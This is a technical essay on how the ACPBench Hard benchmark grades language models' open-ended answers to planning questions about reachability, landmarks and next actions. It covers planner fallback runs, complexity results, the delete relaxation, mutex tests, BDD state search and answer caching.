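A landmark is a proposition that must be true at some point in every plan. Anything in the initial state or the goal is trivially a landmark, so the answer must be a landmark that is in neither, and the grader scores trivial ones 0. For other propositions, the file has one list of known landmarks and another of known non-landmarks. If the model names a proposition p that is on neither list, the grader must check whether some plan never makes p true.

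A planner cannot answer this directly, because a goal describes only the final state. Even if p is false at the end, it may have been true along the way. The grader therefore adds a new proposition u, which stands for "p has not been achieved so far", and changes the task as follows:

- u is true in the initial state: s₀′ = s₀ ∪ {u}.
- u must still be true at the end: s⋆′ = s⋆ ∪ {u}.
- every action that adds p also deletes u: del(a′) = del(a) ∪ {u} if p ∈ add(a).

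All other actions stay as they are, and no action ever adds u.

If the new task has a plan, u is true at the end. Nothing can restore u, so no action in the plan deletes it, and therefore no action in the plan adds p. Since p is false at the start, it stays false throughout, and the same sequence of actions is a plan for the original task that avoids p. Conversely, if the original task has a plan in which p is never true, none of its actions adds p, so none deletes u in the new task, and the sequence is a plan there too. The new task therefore has a plan exactly when p is *not* a landmark. The grader scores the answer 0 if the planner finds a plan and 1 if no plan exists.

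A plan for the new task can never use an action that adds p, so the grader could get the same verdict by removing all such actions and keeping the original goal. The marker u has the same effect without changing the number of actions.

In the printed example, which has ten cars, the ferry is at l1 with c6 on board. The goal requires moving c3 from l0 to l1, and c4 and c6 from l1 to l0. If p is "c3 is on the ferry", two actions add it, boarding c3 at l0 and boarding it at l1, and both now delete u. Car c3 can arrive at l1 only by debarking there, so it must first board the ferry. Every plan that reaches the goal therefore deletes u, and p is a landmark. If p is instead "c1 is on the ferry", the ferry can sail to l0, exchange c6 for c3, sail back, exchange c3 for c4, and deliver c4 to l0. These eight actions never involve c1, so u stays true and the answer is wrong.

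In this example, the grader would not need to run a planner for either answer. Excluding the trivial landmarks and the `not-eq` propositions leaves 19 candidates. The file lists 4 as landmarks (c3 on the ferry, c4 on the ferry, the ferry at l0, the ferry empty) and the other 15 as non-landmarks, so the stored answers cover everything a model could reasonably name.

### The next-action test

In the last type of question, the model must name an action that starts an optimal plan. Let h\*(s) be the number of actions in a shortest plan from the current state s, and let t be the state after applying the model's action a.

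Any plan from t becomes a plan from s if one puts a in front of it. A shortest plan from s is therefore at most one action longer than a shortest plan from t:

h\*(s) ≤ 1 + h\*(t), or h\*(s) − h\*(t) ≤ 1.

No action can bring the goal closer by more than one step. If the difference is exactly 1, then a followed by a shortest plan from t has length h\*(s) and is optimal. If a is the first action of some optimal plan, the rest of that plan takes h\*(s) − 1 actions from t, so the difference is at least 1 and hence exactly 1. The test

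h\*(s) − h\*(t) = 1

therefore accepts an action exactly when an optimal plan can begin with it.

In the printed ferry example, the empty ferry is at l1, car c3 must go to l0 and car c0 must come to l1. The shortest plan has six actions, and three actions are applicable at the start:

| Action | h\*(t) | h\*(s) − h\*(t) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| board c3 at l1 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| sail to l0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
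| board c2 at l1 | 7 | −1 | 0 |

If the ferry sails to l0 without a car, it can fetch c0 first and take c3 back afterwards, but the remaining work still takes six actions, so the trip brings the goal no closer. Boarding c2 doesn't help either, because c2 is already at its destination and would have to be debarked again.

The file lists the first action as correct and the other two as incorrect, and stores 6 for h\*(s). A third list, labelled "maybe", is empty here and is presumably for applicable actions whose status the researchers had not settled. If a model names an applicable action that is in neither the correct nor the incorrect list, the grader applies it and runs an optimal planner from the resulting state t. Inapplicable actions score 0.

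Because the file includes h\*(s), the planner can confirm a correct answer by finding a plan from t with h\*(s) − 1 actions. It need not check for a shorter plan, because the inequality rules one out. To reject an answer, it must show that no plan of that length exists. For reachability and landmark questions, by contrast, finding a plan proves the model wrong, and the planner can confirm a correct answer only by establishing that no plan exists.

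### The unnamed planner

Kokel and colleagues have integrated the graders into the LM Evaluation Harness, an open-source program for running language models on benchmarks. Kokel (2025) explains in *Evaluations for reliable planning* that users install an additional component, `acpbench`, to run the graders. She also lists "sound validators", meaning graders that never accept a wrong answer, among the requirements for a good planning benchmark.

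Whether the fallback run meets that requirement depends on the planner. For reachability questions, *ACPBench Hard* allows "any off-the-shelf planner" but does not name the one used, its time and memory limits, or the score given when it reached either limit. Every complete planner reaches the same verdict with enough time and memory, but a planner can also stop without finding a plan or establishing that there is none. The published scoring rules do not cover that outcome. A grader that treated it as "no plan exists" would give a score of 1 to a reachable proposition whenever the plan was too hard to find.

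The paper does not report how often this could have mattered either. Four of the eight question types can lead to a fallback run. They account for 520 questions per model, or at most 7,800 answers across the fifteen models tested. The true number is lower because many answers match a stored one or meet an empty set. Of the four printed ferry examples of these types, only the action example can lead to a fallback run for an answer that the question allows. But a wrong action always leads to a run when the stored set is not empty, and even the best model answered only 13% of the action questions correctly, so runs that ended with a plan were probably common. It is harder to guess how many runs required a planner to establish that there was no plan. The researchers say only that generating questions and validating answers are "computationally challenging and therefore time consuming".

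## Whether grading is as hard as answering

Kokel and colleagues classify reachability questions as PSPACE-hard to answer and, when the stored answers do not settle the matter, PSPACE-complete to grade. This suggests that the model and the grader face equally hard problems. To test the suggestion, it helps to separate two problems:

- FIND: given a planning task, name an unreachable proposition, or reply "None" if every proposition is reachable.
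- CHECK: given a planning task and a proposition P, decide whether P is unreachable.

The model has to solve FIND. A grader that starts a fallback run has to solve CHECK, which is PSPACE-complete by Bylander's theorem.

### Solving FIND with CHECK

A program that can solve CHECK can also solve FIND. It checks the propositions in F one at a time and returns the first unreachable one, or "None" if all are reachable. This takes at most |F| calls to CHECK, and the program can skip any proposition that is true in the initial state. In the five-car ferry task, 6 of the 18 propositions that the question allows are true at the start, so 12 calls are enough to establish that the answer is "None".

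Every call concerns the original task, so the argument also holds within a single domain. For example, a program that can quickly check any proposition in any ferry task can also quickly answer the question. Answering takes at most |F| times as much work as grading the hardest proposition in the same task.

The argument works because there are few possible answers. It fails for questions that ask for a plan. The five-car task has 24 actions, which can form about 110 billion sequences of eight, and trying them all would take far longer than checking one.

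### Solving CHECK with FIND

For the other direction, suppose we want to know whether a proposition g, which is false at the start, is unreachable in some task. A program for FIND could name some other unreachable proposition, and we still wouldn't know whether g is reachable. We can prevent this by changing the task so that every proposition except g is certain to be reachable.

The new task has one more proposition, w, which is true at the start. Every original action now also requires w. There is also one new action, a one-way switch:

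| Action | Preconditions | Add effects | Delete effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| switch | w | every proposition in F except g | w |

Until the switch, the original actions work as before. The switch makes everything in F except g true, but it also deletes w. Every action requires w and none restores it, so no action can follow the switch.

Every proposition other than g is therefore reachable, either because it is w or because one can perform the switch immediately. The switch cannot help achieve g, so g is reachable in the new task exactly when it is reachable in the old one. The only correct answer to FIND is g if g is unreachable and "None" if it is reachable, so a single call to FIND solves CHECK for g.

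In a ferry task, the supergoal construction could add a g that stands for "c0 and c2 are on the ferry together". The switch would then put every car in several places at once and make even `(not-eq l0 l0)` true. These states make no sense for a ferry, but they do no harm because no ferry action is applicable afterwards. A model could no longer give `(not-eq l0 l0)` as an easy answer and would have to work out whether g is reachable.

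The translation adds only one proposition and one action, so a polynomial-time algorithm for FIND would give one for every problem in PSPACE. FIND and CHECK are therefore equally hard across all planning tasks, up to a polynomial factor. But this direction depends on altering the task, so it does not show that answering is hard in a domain without such a switch.

### Tasks with an easy answer

A different change makes answering trivial but leaves grading as hard as before. Suppose we add to any task a proposition z that is false at the start and appears in no action. Then z is always a correct answer to FIND, and a program can confirm this in one pass through the add effects. CHECK for g is still PSPACE-complete, because z doesn't affect the other propositions.

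The sixty-bit version of the binary counter shows how large the difference can be. With z added, the grader can immediately confirm that z is a correct answer. The answer "bit 60 is 1" is wrong, but that proposition first becomes true after 2⁵⁹ actions, about 5.8 × 10¹⁷, so a planner that had to produce the plan would need 18 years at a billion actions per second.

The model can choose which claim to make, but the grader has to check whatever claim it receives. The model can also guess correctly that g is unreachable, and the grader still has to establish that no sequence of actions leads to g.

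Propositions like z occur in ordinary planning tasks. Planning researchers call a fact static if no action can change it, so a static fact that is false at the start stays false. In the earlier *ACPBench*, Kokel and colleagues give the example of `(location c0)`, since a car can never become a location. For ACPBench Hard, they name false static facts as one source of stored answers and the delete relaxation as another. Both ways of finding answers take polynomial time. A program that used them could therefore answer any reachability question whose stored answers came from them, even if it could not check every other proposition in the task.

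Models' answers to the action questions also tend to make easy claims. Five of the six correct answers from DeepSeek V3 and four of the five from Llama 3.1 405B said that a block cannot be stacked on itself or unstacked from itself. A person can see this at a glance, but the delete relaxation alone cannot prove it, as the previous section explained for stacking.

### Plans as answers

When a question asks for a plan, the answer can be hard to find but is usually easy to check. The standard tool for this is VAL, which executes a plan step by step against the PDDL description. Howey and Long (2003), in *The Automatic Validation Tool for PDDL2.1*, trace VAL to the third International Planning Competition, whose organizers had defined exactly what counts as a valid plan in a version of PDDL with time and numbers. Entrants generated more than 5,000 plans, too many to check by hand. Howey, Long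 and Fox (2004), in *VAL*, also cover continuous effects, where a quantity changes gradually during an action.

Researchers now use VAL to grade language models. Huang and Zhang (2024), in *On the Limit of Language Models as Planning Formalizers*, chose it instead of comparing answers with a stored plan because a problem can have several correct plans. ACPBench Hard has the same difficulty with unreachable propositions, but for plans, execution resolves it with little computation.

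The experiment also shows that VAL can check a plan without information about how it was produced. In one condition, GPT-4o wrote the blocks-world plans itself, and 33 out of 100 were correct. In another, it translated the problem into PDDL and a planner searched for a plan. The planner found 64 plans, and VAL accepted 60. The other four solved GPT-4o's translation but not the original problem, which VAL could detect by executing them against the original description.

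Execution has two limits that matter for ACPBench Hard. If a model claims that a problem has no plan, there is nothing to execute. And although VAL can confirm that a plan works, executing it does not show that no shorter plan exists, which a grader may have to establish for next-action questions.

### The complexity of individual domains

One can object that none of this matters for a benchmark of 1,040 small questions, since a worst-case result implies little about any particular question. Each question in a fixed benchmark has a finite number of possible answers, so in principle a table could store the verdict for each answer, and looking one up would take constant time.

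The planning researcher Malte Helmert argues in *Solving Planning Tasks in Theory and Practice* (2006) that worst-case analysis is of little use for comparing planners because "in the worst case, all planning algorithms are bad." Researchers readily accept planners that need exponential memory, even though polynomial memory would be enough.

Averages over random tasks are not much better. In a random model that Bylander studied, a simple procedure solves the vast majority of tasks. It reports that there is no plan if some goal proposition is false at the start and no action adds it. Otherwise, it keeps applying actions that increase the number of true goal propositions, and stops without an answer if it runs out of such actions before reaching the goal. The same initial test settles the status of z. Helmert considers the procedure useless for any interesting application, despite its good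 average.

Helmert analyzed the domains that researchers actually use, mostly from the planning competitions. *On the Complexity of Planning in Transportation Domains* (Helmert, 2001) covers domains about moving things from place to place, and *New Complexity Results for Classical Planning Benchmarks* (Helmert, 2006) covers later additions. For each domain, he asks how hard it is to decide whether any plan exists, and how hard it is to decide whether a plan with at most k actions exists. The difficulty of the second problem determines whether a program can find the length of an optimal plan efficiently.

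| Domain | Any plan | A plan with at most k actions |
|---|---|---|
| logistics, grid, depot, rovers, satellite, blocks world | polynomial | NP-complete |
| gripper, with two rooms | polynomial | polynomial |
| mystery (transport with limited fuel) | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| airport (ground traffic) | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Promela (communicating processes) | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |

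ACPBench Hard includes versions of the seven domains in the top two rows and none of the others. In gripper, a robot that can hold two objects carries them from one room to another, so the best strategy is obvious. Helmert notes that if the number of rooms and the robot's capacity could vary, no polynomial-time algorithm could find optimal plans unless P = NP.

The ferry domain is not on his list, but his analysis of transport tasks with unlimited fuel applies to it, because the ferry is a single vehicle with room for one car and direct routes between all locations. In these tasks, a program searches the map from each vehicle's starting point to find the roads that vehicle can use. A plan exists exactly when these roads connect every item to its destination, no matter how many items a vehicle can carry.

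Finding an optimal ferry plan is also easy. Each misplaced car needs one voyage from where it is to where it belongs, and unloading it on the way never shortens the plan, so a planner only has to minimize the number of empty voyages. A program can compute that minimum in polynomial time from how many cars must leave and enter each location and which locations the loaded voyages connect. Helmert's hardness proofs do not apply, because the logistics proof relies on a vehicle that can carry many packages at once, and the grid proof relies on a map on which some places are farther apart than others.

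These results support the objection for much of the benchmark, but they cover only the usual kinds of goal in each domain. A fallback run can have an unusual goal, such as the preconditions for stacking a block on itself. Landmark questions also change the actions, so the new task may no longer belong to the domain. This is often harmless in transport domains. For instance, one can test whether a truck must visit some location by deleting that location from the map, and Helmert's method works for any map. In other domains, someone would have to check whether the results still apply.

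A polynomial-time algorithm for a domain also doesn't guarantee that a general planner will be fast, because the algorithm isn't built into the planner. Helmert shows that a simple greedy method finds optimal plans for PSR, a domain about restoring power after faults in an electricity network. Yet he reports that PSR tasks were very challenging for the best planners of the time. Some polynomial-time algorithms are also impractical. Helmert's optimal method for a machine-scheduling domain has a running time on the order of n⁶¹⁴⁴⁰⁰.

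### Optimal plans in logistics

Next-action questions require optimal plan lengths, which are harder to compute than just any plan in most of the domains that Helmert analyzed. In logistics, trucks carry packages within cities and airplanes carry them between cities, with no limit on how many fit in a vehicle. A program can easily find some plan by delivering one package at a time, but to find the shortest plan it has to work out how to combine deliveries.

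A truck starts at a depot and must deliver four packages between three other locations, A, B and C. One package must go from A to B, one from B to A, one from A to C and one from C to A. Loading and unloading each package once takes eight actions. The truck also needs at least four trips, for example to A, B, C and then A again, so the shortest plan has twelve actions.

Suppose a model proposes driving to B first. The truck must return to B later with the package from A, and it must also visit either A or C twice, which makes five trips. After the drive to B, twelve actions remain, so the move brings the goal no closer and scores 0. Driving to A first leaves eleven actions and scores 1.

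With many locations, the planner has to choose which ones the truck visits twice, so that every circular chain of deliveries includes at least one of them. Helmert uses this to reduce feedback vertex set, an NP-complete problem, to logistics. Feedback vertex set is the problem of finding the smallest set of points that can be removed from a network of arrows to leave no cycles.

Approximation does not solve the grader's problem. Helmert gives a polynomial-time algorithm for logistics whose plans are at most a third longer than the shortest. But in the example, the score depends on whether eleven or twelve actions remain, and an algorithm with that guarantee could return a twelve-action plan in either case.

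### New domains and larger instances

A small change to the rules can also make it hard to decide whether any plan exists. Mystery resembles logistics, except that each location has a limited supply of fuel and a vehicle uses one unit whenever it leaves. If every location has one unit and a truck must deliver a package to each, the truck needs a route that visits every location exactly once. Deciding whether a map has such a route is NP-complete.

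The Airport domain is harder still. Aircraft move along taxiways, and safety rules prevent them from occupying certain segments at the same time. Helmert proves that the domain is PSPACE-complete by encoding a puzzle in which tokens slide around a network but must never be adjacent. For some Airport tasks, even the shortest plan is exponentially long. The domain was used in a planning competition, where some of the tasks were based on realistic data from Munich Airport.

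Even a PSPACE-complete domain can include easy questions. In Promela tasks, the goal is a deadlock, a state in which no process in a system can continue. One family of competition tasks has n philosophers who each need two forks to eat. In Helmert's model, the shortest plan always takes 2n steps. Every philosopher puts down one fork, picks it up again and then waits forever for a second one. These tasks are easy because their instances follow a regular pattern, but the domain allows much harder ones.

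The worst case therefore matters for grading when someone adds a new domain, generates larger or less regular instances, or asks for optimal actions. A grader's success on the existing questions is weak evidence that it will handle these cases. For a domain like ferry, a fast method has been proven to exist, but this helps a grader that relies on a general planner only if the planner finds an equally fast way to reach the verdict.

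## Working out answers in advance

Benchmark writers can do much of the checking before any model answers. If they store a verdict for every proposition a model could name, the grader only has to look it up, however long the verdict took to reach. Kokel and colleagues did part of this work for ACPBench Hard. They used tests that need little computation to find propositions that are certainly unreachable, and they left out any state in which the known facts did not settle the correct answer.

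### The delete relaxation as an algorithm

Planners use the delete relaxation, which ignores every action's delete effects, mainly to estimate how far a state is from the goal. Hoffmann (2011), in *The Metric-FF Planning System*, gives a procedure that also works for labelling propositions:

1. Let P₀ be the set of propositions that are true in the initial state, and let t = 0.
2. Find every action whose preconditions all lie in Pₜ.
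3. Add the add effects of these actions to Pₜ, and call the result Pₜ₊₁.
4. If Pₜ₊₁ = Pₜ, stop. Otherwise increase t by 1 and go back to step 2.

Hoffmann's version also stops once the goal appears, but for labelling it is run until a round adds no new propositions. A task with n propositions therefore needs at most n + 1 rounds. Each round looks at every action once, so the whole procedure takes polynomial time.

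In the five-car ferry task, the ferry starts at l0 with c2 on board. Leaving aside the `not-eq` propositions, the procedure runs as follows:

| Round | New propositions | Total |
|---|---|---|
| start | c0, c1 and c3 at l0; c4 at l1; c2 on board; the ferry at l0 | 6 |
| 1 | c2 at l0; the ferry is empty; the ferry at l1 | 9 |
| 2 | c0, c1, c3 and c4 each on board; c2 at l1 | 14 |
| 3 | c0, c1 and c3 at l1; c4 at l0 | 18 |

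A fourth round adds nothing new. By round 2, the ferry counts as being at both locations and as both empty and carrying c2, so c0 can board at l0 while c4 boards at l1.

Any proposition missing from the procedure's final set is unreachable. Suppose that k real actions lead to a state sₖ. We can show by induction that every proposition in sₖ is also in Pₖ. This is true at the start, since P₀ is the initial state. If it is true after k actions, the preconditions of the next action are in sₖ and therefore in Pₖ, so the procedure puts that action's add effects into Pₖ₊₁. The next state contains only these effects and propositions from sₖ, so all of its propositions are in Pₖ₊₁ too. The final set therefore contains every proposition that any sequence of actions can make true.

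The converse fails. The final set contains both "the ferry is empty" and "c0 is on the ferry", although no reachable state contains both. In a question about this pair, the relaxation would wrongly count the pair as reachable.

The relaxation can also count a single unreachable proposition as reachable. In the blocks world, it allows block b to be stacked on itself, so it adds `(on b b)`, which can never be true.

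Kokel and colleagues write in *ACPBench* that planning methods "(under)approximate" reachability with the delete relaxation, and they use the same word in *ACPBench Hard*. The relaxation actually overestimates the set of reachable propositions and underestimates the set of unreachable ones. Kvarnström's lecture slides, *Planning Graphs* (2018), use clearer terms for approximations of this kind, calling what the approximation includes "possibly reachable" and what it leaves out "definitely unreachable". The error doesn't affect the stored answers, which come from the "definitely unreachable" group. It would matter if someone took the relaxation's final set as a list of reachable propositions and concluded from it that the correct answer was "None".

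### Static propositions and mutual exclusion

The procedure also leaves out every static proposition that is false at the start. But Kokel and colleagues treat these propositions as a separate source of answers, because the planning methods they rely on consider only propositions that some action changes. There can be many of them. The PDDL file for the five-car task allows any of the seven objects as each argument of `not-eq`, which gives 49 propositions. Two are true and the other 47 can never become true, though the question leaves all of them out.

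For actions, static propositions produce absurd examples, such as boarding a location at a car. *ACPBench* therefore mostly avoids them and instead makes up actions that the domain doesn't have, such as boarding a car into an airplane.

To catch the empty ferry with a car on board, a program has to keep track of which propositions can be true together. Fišer and Komenda (2018), in *Fact-Alternating Mutex Groups for Classical Planning*, define a mutex (short for "mutual exclusion") as a set of propositions that no reachable state contains in full. A common test for mutexes repeats the procedure above with pairs in place of single propositions. It starts with all pairs that are true in the initial state. An action becomes usable once the test has reached every pair of its preconditions. It then adds two kinds of pair:

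- any two of its own add effects;
- one of its add effects together with any proposition q that it does not delete, provided that q can be true together with each of its preconditions.

When no new pairs appear, the pairs still missing are mutexes.

In the ferry task, only debarking makes the ferry empty. Debarking c0 takes c0 off the ferry, so the pair "the ferry is empty" and "c0 is on the ferry" could become true only by debarking another car while c0 stayed on board. That requires two cars on board at once, but a second car can board only if the ferry is empty while the first is on it. Each pair can be reached only after the other, and neither is true at the start, so the test never reaches either.

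The pair test also rules out `(on b b)`. The only action that adds it is stacking b on itself, which requires both "the hand is holding b" and "b is clear". The test never reaches this pair, so the action never becomes usable.

A program can also list potential mutexes first and then rule some out. The pseudocode in *Planning Through Stochastic Local Search and Temporal Action Graphs in LPG* (2011) records a pair of propositions as a potential mutex when one action adds the first and deletes the second, and removes the pair if another action allows both.

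Testing pairs of propositions can miss some unreachable actions. If the ferry had room for two cars, any two of c0, c1 and c2 could be on board together, but never all three. An action that required all three on board would pass the pair test, and only a test on triples would rule it out. But there are many more triples to test. 18 propositions form 153 pairs and 816 triples, and the 63 eligible propositions of a twenty-car task form 1,953 pairs and 39,711 triples. Fišer and Komenda note that the test becomes exact if the sets are large enough, but that the computation grows exponentially with their size. Kvarnström says that examining triples is not worth the extra computation for the planner he describes.

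No fast method is likely to find every invariant (a fact that holds in every reachable state). Fišer and Komenda prove that finding the largest set of propositions of which at most one can be true in any reachable state is PSPACE-complete. Helmert and Röger (2024), in *Invariants and Mutexes*, say that polynomial-time methods find only some of the useful invariants, though usually at least the obvious ones.

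### Plans as evidence of reachability

Showing that a proposition is reachable is often easier, because any sequence of applicable actions shows that some propositions are reachable. Researchers call such a sequence a rollout, especially if a program chose the actions at random. For *ACPBench*, Kokel and colleagues took reachable propositions from the last state of a sequence, but propositions from earlier states are also reachable.

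Rollouts can also establish that the answer is "None". In the five-car task, 6 of the 18 eligible propositions are true at the start. The eight-action plan from the first section makes another 7 true along the way: the ferry is at l1, the ferry is empty, c0 and c4 are on board, c0 and c2 are at l1, and c4 is at l0. That leaves five. After the plan, the ferry is empty at l1, and ten more actions are enough:

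- board c2, sail to l0 and debark c2, which puts c2 at l0;
- board c1, sail to l1 and debark c1, which puts c1 first on board and then at l1;
- sail to l0, board c3, sail to l1 and debark c3, which does the same for c3.

The eighteen actions together make every eligible proposition true at some point, so none is unreachable. The propositions don't have to be true at the same time, and several separate plans would work equally well. ACPBench Hard does not explain how everything was shown to be reachable in such states, but its generation process already computes several plans for each problem, which would supply much of the evidence.

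A proposition that never appears in a rollout may still be reachable. In the twenty-bit counter, for example, only the lowest ten bits ever become 1 in a rollout of 1,000 steps, and bit 20 first becomes 1 after 524,288 steps. Fišer and Komenda mention a method by Mukherji and Schubert that infers mutexes from states visited on random walks. The mutexes may not hold in other states, so another program has to verify them.

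### Two questions with complete labels

In two of the printed ferry examples, these methods can label every eligible answer. In the landmark question, the stored lists of 4 landmarks and 15 non-landmarks cover every eligible proposition, and a single plan is enough to identify the 15. The eight-action plan described earlier takes c6 to l0, c3 to l1 and c4 to l0. Only four eligible propositions become true during that plan: the ferry is at l0, the ferry is empty, c3 is on board, and c4 is on board. The other 15 therefore cannot be landmarks.

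Working backward from the goal can confirm the remaining four. Car c4 must get to l0, and the only way to do this is to debark it there, so c4 must be on board and the ferry must be at l0. The same holds for c3 at l1, and c3 can board only when the ferry is empty. Kokel and colleagues used a published method that finds some landmarks in each task but may miss others. It missed none here, and if it had, at most four planner runs would have found them.

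In the next-action question, the file labels all three applicable actions. An optimal planner can produce these labels by computing the remaining distance after each action. This takes up to one planner run per action, so the ALFWorld state with 99 applicable actions would require up to 99 runs.

No eligible answer to either ferry question can lead to a fallback run. The twenty-car action question could have had complete labels too. The delete relaxation finds both unreachable actions in the same pass, and short plans show that the other 82 are reachable, but the file contains only `(sail l0 l0)`. The researchers say that "for practical reasons" they keep a subset of the unreachable propositions they generate, which is meant to speed up grading. Keeping both actions and noting that the list was complete would have eliminated all fallback runs for this question.

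### Planner runs and cached verdicts

When the quick methods leave some propositions in doubt, the benchmark's builders can run a planner on each of them. A reachability question takes at most |F| runs, one for each proposition, and an action question takes at most |A|. A program can skip the runs for anything that a rollout has reached or a quick test has ruled out.

The alternative is to wait until models answer, then cache each verdict the first time a fallback run produces it. The verdict on `(sail l1 l1)` depends on the task and the action, not on which model proposed it, so if a second model gives the same answer to the same question, the grader can look up the result.

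Caching never requires more planner runs than labelling everything, because a grader runs the planner at most once for each proposition in a question. The limit is therefore |F| runs per question, however many models are tested. With few models, caching needs far fewer runs. For the twenty-car action question, complete labelling without any quick tests would take up to 83 runs, while caching would take at most fifteen for fifteen models that answer once each.

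Labelling everything in advance still has an advantage, because the amount of computation it requires is known before the benchmark is released. With caching, grading the first answer that names a difficult proposition has to wait for the verdict, and if the run reaches a time limit, there is no verdict to save.

People run the ACPBench Hard graders on their own machines, so a cached verdict helps others only if the maintainers collect and publish it. A published cache would also ensure that two laboratories with different planners gave the same score to the same answer, although a mistake in it would affect everyone.

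A central server would make sharing easier. Tantakoun, Garey and colleagues plan to publish the questions from *ALPSBench* (2026), a benchmark about writing and repairing PDDL descriptions, keep the reference domains private, and grade submissions through an online service. They want to keep the answers out of future models' training data, but such a service could also store every verdict in one place.

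### Searching all states at once

A program that searches every reachable state can label all propositions and actions in one pass. It records each proposition the first time it is true and each action the first time it is applicable. Once there are no new states, whatever it has not recorded is unreachable. With separate planner runs, each run that establishes unreachability may have to search all the states again.

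The five-car ferry task has 224 reachable states and 544 transitions between them, few enough to keep in memory. A program can also use them to label the other two kinds of question. To test whether p is a landmark, it removes all states in which p is true and checks whether the goal is still reachable. For next-action questions, it works backward from the goal states, one transition at a time, to find the distance to the goal from every state.

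Twenty cars give 23 million states, which is still manageable for a one-time computation. Forty cars give 46 trillion, too many to visit one at a time, but a search can process large sets of states together. *Planning with binary decision diagrams* (Helmert, 2009) describes a breadth-first search that does this with binary decision diagrams (BDDs).

A BDD represents a set of states as a series of yes-or-no questions about the propositions, in a fixed order. Each answer leads to another question, until the last answer determines whether the state belongs to the set. If two branches continue in exactly the same way, the diagram stores the continuation only once.

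In the ferry domain, the questions can cover the cars one by one. Each car must be at l0, at l1 or on board. Later questions depend only on whether an earlier car was on board, so each car leaves only two cases to distinguish. With forty cars, a BDD with fewer than 400 questions represents all 46 trillion reachable states.

The search starts with a BDD that represents only the initial state. As Edelkamp and Kissmann explain in *Limits and Possibilities of BDDs in State Space Search*, one computation on a set of states gives every state reachable from it by one action. The program adds these states to the set and repeats the computation until the set stops growing. It can then check whether each proposition is true in any state in the set, without listing the states.

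This can fail in two ways. First, the search may need too many rounds. In the twenty-bit counter, each round adds only one state, so the search takes more than a million rounds even though the final set is simple. Second, the diagrams may become too large. *On the Complexity of BDDs for State Space Search* (Edelkamp and Kissmann, 2011) says that BDDs usually save huge amounts of memory, but that in some domains the savings are moderate at best. It describes determining whether BDDs work well for a given domain as an open problem.

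One example is the game Connect Four, in which two players drop discs into columns and try to line up four. If play could continue after someone had won, a binary decision diagram (BDD) of polynomial size could represent all possible positions, given a suitable order of questions. Because the game ends when someone gets four in a row, the diagram is exponentially large in every order. A small change to a domain can therefore determine whether this way of labelling is practical.

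### States that ACPBench Hard leaves out

Kokel and colleagues avoided most of this computation by using only states for which they knew at least one unreachable proposition or knew that all propositions were reachable.

Suppose a state has exactly one unreachable proposition, which only an exhaustive search can prove unreachable. The quick tests don't find it and no plan reaches it, so the researchers skip the state. If the state also had an unreachable proposition that a quick test could find, they would keep the state, but a model could then give that easier answer. So no question in the benchmark requires a model to find an unreachable proposition that the researchers' own methods could not, and the benchmark is likely to underrepresent the states in which finding a correct answer is hardest.

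The strength of this effect depends on how many states were skipped, which the paper does not report. In the ferry domain it is probably weak, because short plans reach every eligible proposition. The rule also does little to make fallback runs easier. A model can still name a proposition whose status is in doubt, as long as the file contains some other unreachable proposition, and the grader then has to determine whether the named proposition is reachable.

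The blocks-world questions are harder to explain. *ACPBench Hard* names only two methods for finding unreachable propositions, static propositions and the delete relaxation, and neither finds `(on b b)` in the usual version of the domain. "None" would also be wrong, because `(on b b)` is unreachable. If only these two methods were used, the skip rule should have excluded every ordinary blocks-world state, yet the benchmark has ten reachability questions for every domain. The researchers may also have used mutual exclusion, as they did for *ACPBench*, or decided that `(on b b)` was not an eligible answer. If they instead treated everything in the relaxation's final set as reachable, the grader would score `(on b b)` as wrong without running a planner.

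### Multiple choice and planted errors

Multiple choice removes the grading problem. A question writer needs a verdict only for each option and can take it from lists of propositions that are already labelled. Kokel and colleagues' four-option questions, for example, need four verdicts each. Doubtful propositions never appear as options, and grading never requires a fallback run.

The multiple-choice format also removes the need to produce an answer. A model can compare four statements and reject the implausible ones, and a random guess is right a quarter of the time. Kokel and colleagues found that GPT-4o made considerably more errors on open-ended questions than on the yes-or-no and multiple-choice versions for every type of question except validation. IBM describes a similar pattern for the more recent GPT-OSS-120B, which did decently on the two closed formats but struggled with open-ended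 questions.

Tantakoun and colleagues found a way to ask open-ended questions and still grade them by comparison with a stored answer. For one part of ALPSBench, they took actions from eight newly written domains and planted errors in some of them by adding a proposition that did not belong, removing one that did, or inserting the opposite of a precondition among the effects. A model then has to judge whether the action contains an error, choose the error from a list, or name the proposition responsible. Each of the 120 problems appears in all three formats. The researchers know the correct answer because they made the change themselves.

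The table gives the average accuracy of the nine models tested, in percent, when the prompt contained no solved examples.

| Planted error | Yes or no | Multiple choice | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| added proposition | 83.0 | 69.8 | 54.9 |
| removed proposition | 70.5 | 75.3 | 44.5 |
| reversed proposition | 85.4 | 68.1 | 53.7 |
| any of the three, without a hint | 76.7 | 62.5 | 58.3 |

The open-ended questions have the lowest scores in every row. They trail the yes-or-no questions partly because guessing alone is enough to get about half of the yes-or-no questions right. The gap between open-ended and multiple-choice questions is over 30 points for removed propositions but only about 4 when the question contains no hint about the type of error, so having to produce an answer lowers scores much more on some questions than on others.

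Planting errors works because each question asks about one particular change. Planting an error would not be enough for an open-ended reachability question. An author could make a proposition unreachable by removing every action that adds it, but a model might name a different unreachable proposition, which the grader would then have to check.

The method also relies on the planted change making a difference. If the ferry's sailing action no longer requires the two locations to be different, the ferry can sail from l0 to l0. The action then deletes "the ferry is at l0" and adds it again, so the state stays the same. A model could reasonably find nothing seriously wrong with the altered action, but a comparison with the stored answer would mark it wrong. Similarly, an added precondition matters in a given task only if some reachable state meets all the other preconditions but not the new one.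 Whoever plants the error would have to determine whether such a state exists, which is itself a reachability question.

In the other part of ALPSBench, a model writes all the actions of a PDDL domain from a description, and there are many correct ways to write them. Here Tantakoun and colleagues do run a planner. For the easy and medium domains, it generates the 100 best plans for each of two problems, and VAL checks whether every plan from the model's domain works in the reference domain and vice versa. If any plan fails, the domains differ. If all of them work, the grader accepts the domains as equivalent, although they could still differ on plans or problems outside the sample.

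## Limiting the planner run and scoring undecided answers

For reachability, action and landmark questions, the planner can refute a wrong answer by finding one plan, but it must rule out every plan to confirm a correct one. Correct answers therefore tend to take longest to grade, unless they match a stored answer or a quick test settles them. Nobody can predict how long a run will take, so the grader needs a time limit and a rule for scoring answers still undecided when it expires.

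The limit at least caps the total running time. Each model answers 520 questions that can lead to a fallback run. At 30 minutes per run, grading one model takes at most 260 hours of planner time, or about eleven days on one processor.

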